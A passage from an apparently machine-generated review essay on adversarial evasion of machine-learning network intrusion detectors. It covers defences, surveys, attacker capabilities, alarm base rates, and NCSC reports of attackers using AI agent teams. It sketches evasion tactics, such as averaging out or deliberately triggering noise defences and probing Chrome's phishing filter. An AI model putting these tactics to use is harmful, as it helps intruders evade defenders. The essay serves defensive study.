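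It is also unclear how well AMDS recognises altered flows. Olukola and Rahimi report an AUROC of 0.943 for the single-step attack and a threshold set for 10% false positives. Together, these figures imply that AMDS should catch at least 43% of the altered flows, yet in another test it flagged 2.4%. One explanation is that AMDS clears a flow without calculating the suspicion score if the classifiers confidently agree. An attacker who made most of them confident in the wrong answer would then avoid the check.

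Unlike most of this literature, the study includes attackers who know the defence. In the stronger of two adaptive tests, AMDS had an accuracy of 94.4% and the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time. But the undefended classifiers were more accurate against the same attack, at 95.8%, so the attack was weak with or without AMDS. The attack was meant to lower the suspicion score but never did. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that lowering all three signals at once may be difficult, but a poor search would give the same result, and they do not claim that AMDS is guaranteed to be robust.

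### Adding noise to mislead the attacker

Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP) tries to make probing less informative to an attacker. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) assumes that an attacker can infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times. AFP monitors these signs and the traffic, and when they change suddenly, it adds random noise to the features that have moved furthest from normal. It needs neither labels nor altered examples, so in principle any kind of detector could use it.

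They tested it on a random forest with CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The defence raised accuracy under all three attacks while making the forest miss more malicious traffic:

| Attack | Accuracy, before → after AFP | Malicious flows caught, before → after AFP |
|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% → 89.1% | 18% → 3% |
| Examples from a substitute model | 25.5% → 61.5% | 95% → 42% |
| Search along the decision boundary | 17% → 90% | 10% → 1% |

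The accuracy figures are misleading because most of the flows are benign. Of the 1,314,720 test flows, 143,849 are malicious, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 89.1% accurate, the same as AFP against silent probing. The substitute-model attack had mainly caused false alarms. AFP reduced these, but in doing so missed more than half of the malicious flows. The boundary test used only 100 flows.

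Ennaji and colleagues also report 99.3% accuracy and 97% detection when AFP alters only suspicious flows. In that test it altered 100 of the 1.3 million flows, too few to affect either figure noticeably. The result shows that AFP does little harm when it alters few flows, but doesn't show that it stops evasion.

No test involved an attacker who knew about AFP. Such an attacker could repeat each probe and average the results, since the noise is as likely to raise a feature as to lower it. More damagingly, the attacker could deliberately trigger the defence and send the real attack while the noise makes the forest miss malicious flows. With an autoencoder, the same tactic might be more likely to cause many false alarms than to hide the attack, because independent noise breaks the relationships between features and raises the reconstruction error.

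## What surveys and deployed systems show

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far in a laboratory, against detectors they had trained themselves. Literature reviews can show how typical those detectors and attackers are, and reports from defenders may show whether intruders use such attacks.

### What researchers chose to attack

No published review seems to count studies by whether the detector was supervised, semi-supervised or unsupervised. The closest is the 2021 review by Alatwi and Morisset, who found 130 papers in five databases and kept 61, each involving at least one deep neural network. They accepted all three types of detector but did not report how many there were of each.

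Their list of the models in each study shows that roughly 12 of the 61 include an autoencoder, an isolation forest or another model that usually trains without attack labels. Six of those 12 include Kitsune, so a large part of the evidence on anomaly detectors concerns one system. About half of the 12 also include an ordinary classifier, which is needed to compare the two types. No model on the list is recognisable as a detector trained on a few labels and a lot of unlabelled traffic.

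The count is approximate because a model's name doesn't always show how it was trained. An autoencoder, for instance, can be the first stage of a supervised classifier. The term "anomaly-based" is also unreliable. Alatwi and Morisset use it for a system that Aiken and Scott-Hayward attacked in 2019, although its models were supervised classifiers such as a random forest and logistic regression.

Apruzzese and colleagues covered the literature up to March 2021 and listed 39 attack scenarios, a few of them from the same paper. The 60% and 12% in the table are the reviewers' own figures, and the rest come from counting the entries in their lists.

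| Share of entries with | Alatwi and Morisset (61 studies) | Apruzzese and colleagues (39 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with full knowledge | 60% | 44% |
| Poisoning | 12% | 10% |
| Edited features instead of traffic | No count | 87% |
| Data from KDD Cup 1999 or NSL-KDD | 48% | 33% |
| An anomaly detector among the targets | About 20% | At least 13% |

The two reviews may differ on full knowledge because Alatwi and Morisset included only studies that used a deep network, and gradient attacks suit deep networks best. The 87% figure for edited features may be slightly too high because Apruzzese and colleagues counted Hashemi and colleagues' work in that group, although part of it altered packets.

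Alatwi and Morisset give no matching figure. Six standard gradient-based attacks, most of them developed on images, make up 69% of the attack methods they counted. They point out that the fast gradient sign method can add 0.1 to a feature that must be 0 or 1, or assign one flow to several categories at once. In 22 of the 39 scenarios on the other list, the researchers did not check whether the altered traffic was still possible and malicious.

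Old data remained common for longer than Apruzzese and colleagues' list suggests. They noted a welcome move towards newer datasets. On their list, seven of the eight scenarios from 2018 use the KDD data, but only one of the 16 from 2020 and 2021 does. On Alatwi and Morisset's longer list, 15 of the 38 studies from those two years still used it. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) also found both older and newer datasets in use.

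Later reviews still do not compare supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised detectors. The 2024 survey by Ennaji and colleagues groups attacks by what the attacker knows. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers tabular models in general, and intrusion detection is only one of its subjects.

Ennaji and colleagues write that Kitsune's timing features make it easy to evade and that its fully unsupervised design makes this worse. The timing attacks on Kitsune support the first claim. Ennaji and colleagues cite no test of the second, and Han and colleagues' results count against it as a general rule, since the isolation forest also learned without attack labels and was the hardest of six models to evade.

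### What an intruder could know and do

Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker by five kinds of "power": access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, the ability to see the detector's output, and the ability to change packets or features. Their typical attacker already controls at least one device inside the network and wants to spread unnoticed.

These powers depend on the kind of detector. The table applies them to two hypothetical detectors in the same company. One is a classifier that the company trains on stored, labelled flows, and the other is an autoencoder that, like Kitsune, learns from live traffic.

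| Power | Classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Read the training data | Unlikely, because it is on a protected machine | Partial, because the intruder can record the captured device's own traffic |
| Add to the training data | Uncertain, because the company chooses what to store | Likely for an intruder who is present during training |
| Know the features | Partial, by guessing | Partial, or full if the company uses public code unchanged |
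| Know the trained model | Unlikely | Unlikely, because it depends on local traffic |
| See the detector's answers | Rare | Rare |
| Change packets | Yes, those the intruder sends | Yes, those the intruder sends |

Most detectors analyse similar features, such as the duration of a connection or the number of bytes it carries. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore think an expert would guess some of a detector's features correctly but would rarely know all of them.

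Learning what the detector has decided is much harder, and an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed would have to spread the tests over days or weeks. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three ways to learn the results. The detector may automatically block what it detects, the intruder may gain access to the defenders' console, or the company may use a commercial product that the intruder can also buy.

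Buying the product should help an intruder more against a classifier than against an autoencoder. If the vendor trains one classifier for all its customers, the intruder's copy will match the target's apart from local settings. An autoencoder that learns on site would have different weights and a different threshold in the intruder's laboratory than on the target's network. Stealing the vendor's training data could therefore endanger every customer who uses the classifier, but it would reveal little about an autoencoder trained on a customer's own network.

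The classifier has the advantage against poisoning, however. Apruzzese and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic unless the intruder can read the training data, because otherwise the intruder cannot tell whether the detector will learn from the planted traffic. This objection is weaker for an autoencoder that trains on every packet it receives. The intruder's main difficulty would be timing, since a detector that trains only once, on the day of installation, offers a single short opportunity, while one that retrains every week offers many.

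In their view, the most realistic attacker changes real packets, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. Only one of the 39 scenarios they list meets all four conditions, the 2019 attack in which Aiken and Scott-Hayward disguised a flood of connection requests.

The reviews report different results for that attack. Apruzzese and colleagues write that detection fell from 99.9% to 70%, while Alatwi and Morisset write that it fell from 100% to 0%. They may be describing different classifiers or different changes to the traffic. One of the changes was to the packet rate, which may have weakened the flood as well as disguising it. The experiment provides no evidence about detectors trained without attack labels.

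Han and colleagues' attack comes close to the same standard, and its targets included anomaly detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues list it as needing hundreds of queries to the detector, but the version published in 2021 used none. The attacker needed some benign traffic, which an intruder with a compromised device could probably record.

### Why most alarms are false

An operator who fears evasion could lower the threshold so that disguised traffic still exceeds it, but the rarity of malicious traffic limits this approach.

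Suppose a network carries a million flows a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector with a 1% false positive rate raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 benign flows. Even if it also catches all 100 malicious flows, about 99% of its alarms are false. At one minute per alarm, checking a day's alarms would take about 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

In general, if a share π of the traffic is malicious, the detector catches a share *d* of it, and the false positive rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are correct is:

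precision = πd / [ πd + (1 − π) f ]

Public datasets hide this problem because attacks make up so much of their traffic. In CIC-IDS2017, 19.7% of the flows are malicious, so the same detector, with the same 1% false positive rate, would have a precision of 96%.

The next table applies the formula to three detectors tested on CIC-IDS2017, assuming that one flow or packet in 10,000 is malicious. The detection rates are for undisguised traffic.

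| Detector | False positive rate | Caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePO+ (autoencoder with masks) | 10% | 64 | 99,990 | 0.06% |
| RePO+ | 1% | 35 | 9,999 | 0.35% |
| Fernández and Xu's classifier | 0.5% | 97 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Fernández and Xu's autoencoder | 0.013% | 23 | 130 | 15% |

Lowering RePO+'s threshold from the 1% setting to the 10% setting catches 29 more malicious packets but adds about 90,000 false alarms, or about 3,100 for each extra detection. Hashemi and Keller measured RePO+'s resistance to evasion at the 10% setting, which would produce too many false alarms for a company with this traffic. At a higher, practical threshold, an attacker would need to disguise less to avoid detection.

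Classifiers have the same problem. Fernández and Xu's classifier caught nearly every attack, but 98 of every 100 alarms would still be false on this network. Operators can try adversarial training on a classifier, which may move its decision boundary without adding many false alarms. With an autoencoder, they depend more on the threshold.

In one respect, the calculation makes detectors look worse than they do in practice, because it treats every flow as a separate case. A port scan can produce thousands of malicious flows from a single address, and software can group them into one alarm. False alarms are harder to group if they come from many unrelated devices. They most help an intruder who sends only a few flows a day, because the few correct alarms are easy to overlook among thousands of false ones.

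### Looking for attacks in the field

This literature contains no documented case of an attacker using adversarial examples to get past a deployed NIDS that relies on machine learning.

The nearest example is an attack on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, described by Apruzzese and colleagues and carried out by researchers rather than criminals. The researchers could not read the filter's code, but the browser displays a warning whenever it classifies a page as malicious, so they could test as many pages as they liked. From the results, they worked out the type of model, its parameters and its most important features. They then disguised a phishing page, lowering its score from 0.99 to 0.45. The attack shows that a deployed detector can fail in this way when anyone can see its output, but an intruder can rarely see the output of a NIDS.

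ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, describes malware that tries to avoid detection by rewriting or disguising its own code while running. This is also deliberate evasion, but it changes the program rather than the pattern of its network traffic.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened. A successful evasion raises no alarm, so it may go uninvestigated. An operator who later discovered the intrusion would need the recorded traffic and the model's scores to tell whether the attacker had disguised the traffic or the detector had missed undisguised traffic.

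Intruders also have easier options than crafting adversarial traffic. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began through flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may produce traffic that looks benign without having to optimise it.

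AI could change this by making sustained, automated attacks cheap. In November 2026, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attackers who use teams of AI agents to break into networks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by humans without the tools, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* mentions leaked passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected programming interfaces.

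The NCSC also described the activity as noisy and easy to detect, whereas adversarial examples are designed to evade detection. This suggests that the attackers it observed were succeeding without disguising their traffic. It does not show that learned detectors would withstand attackers who tried to evade them. The agency mostly learns of attacks that somebody has noticed, and the published accounts do not identify the victims' detectors, so they cannot show whether supervised or anomaly-based systems did better.

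AI agents weaken one argument that evasion is impractical, because they can run thousands of tests without tiring and, according to the NCSC, learn instantly from their failures. But they learn from the replies of the systems they attack, and those replies do not show whether a NIDS has raised an alarm.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency recommends tripwires, such as fake credentials placed where no legitimate user would go. These avoid the base-rate problem because benign activity rarely sets them off, so an alarm is likely to be genuine. Altering packet timing or size does not help an intruder who uses the credentials.

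This may change. The NCSC warned that future tools could prioritize stealth, although in an assessment of the period to 2027 it expects AI mainly to improve existing techniques. In early December 2026, about a week after its post on noisy attacks, the agency published another post, titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.
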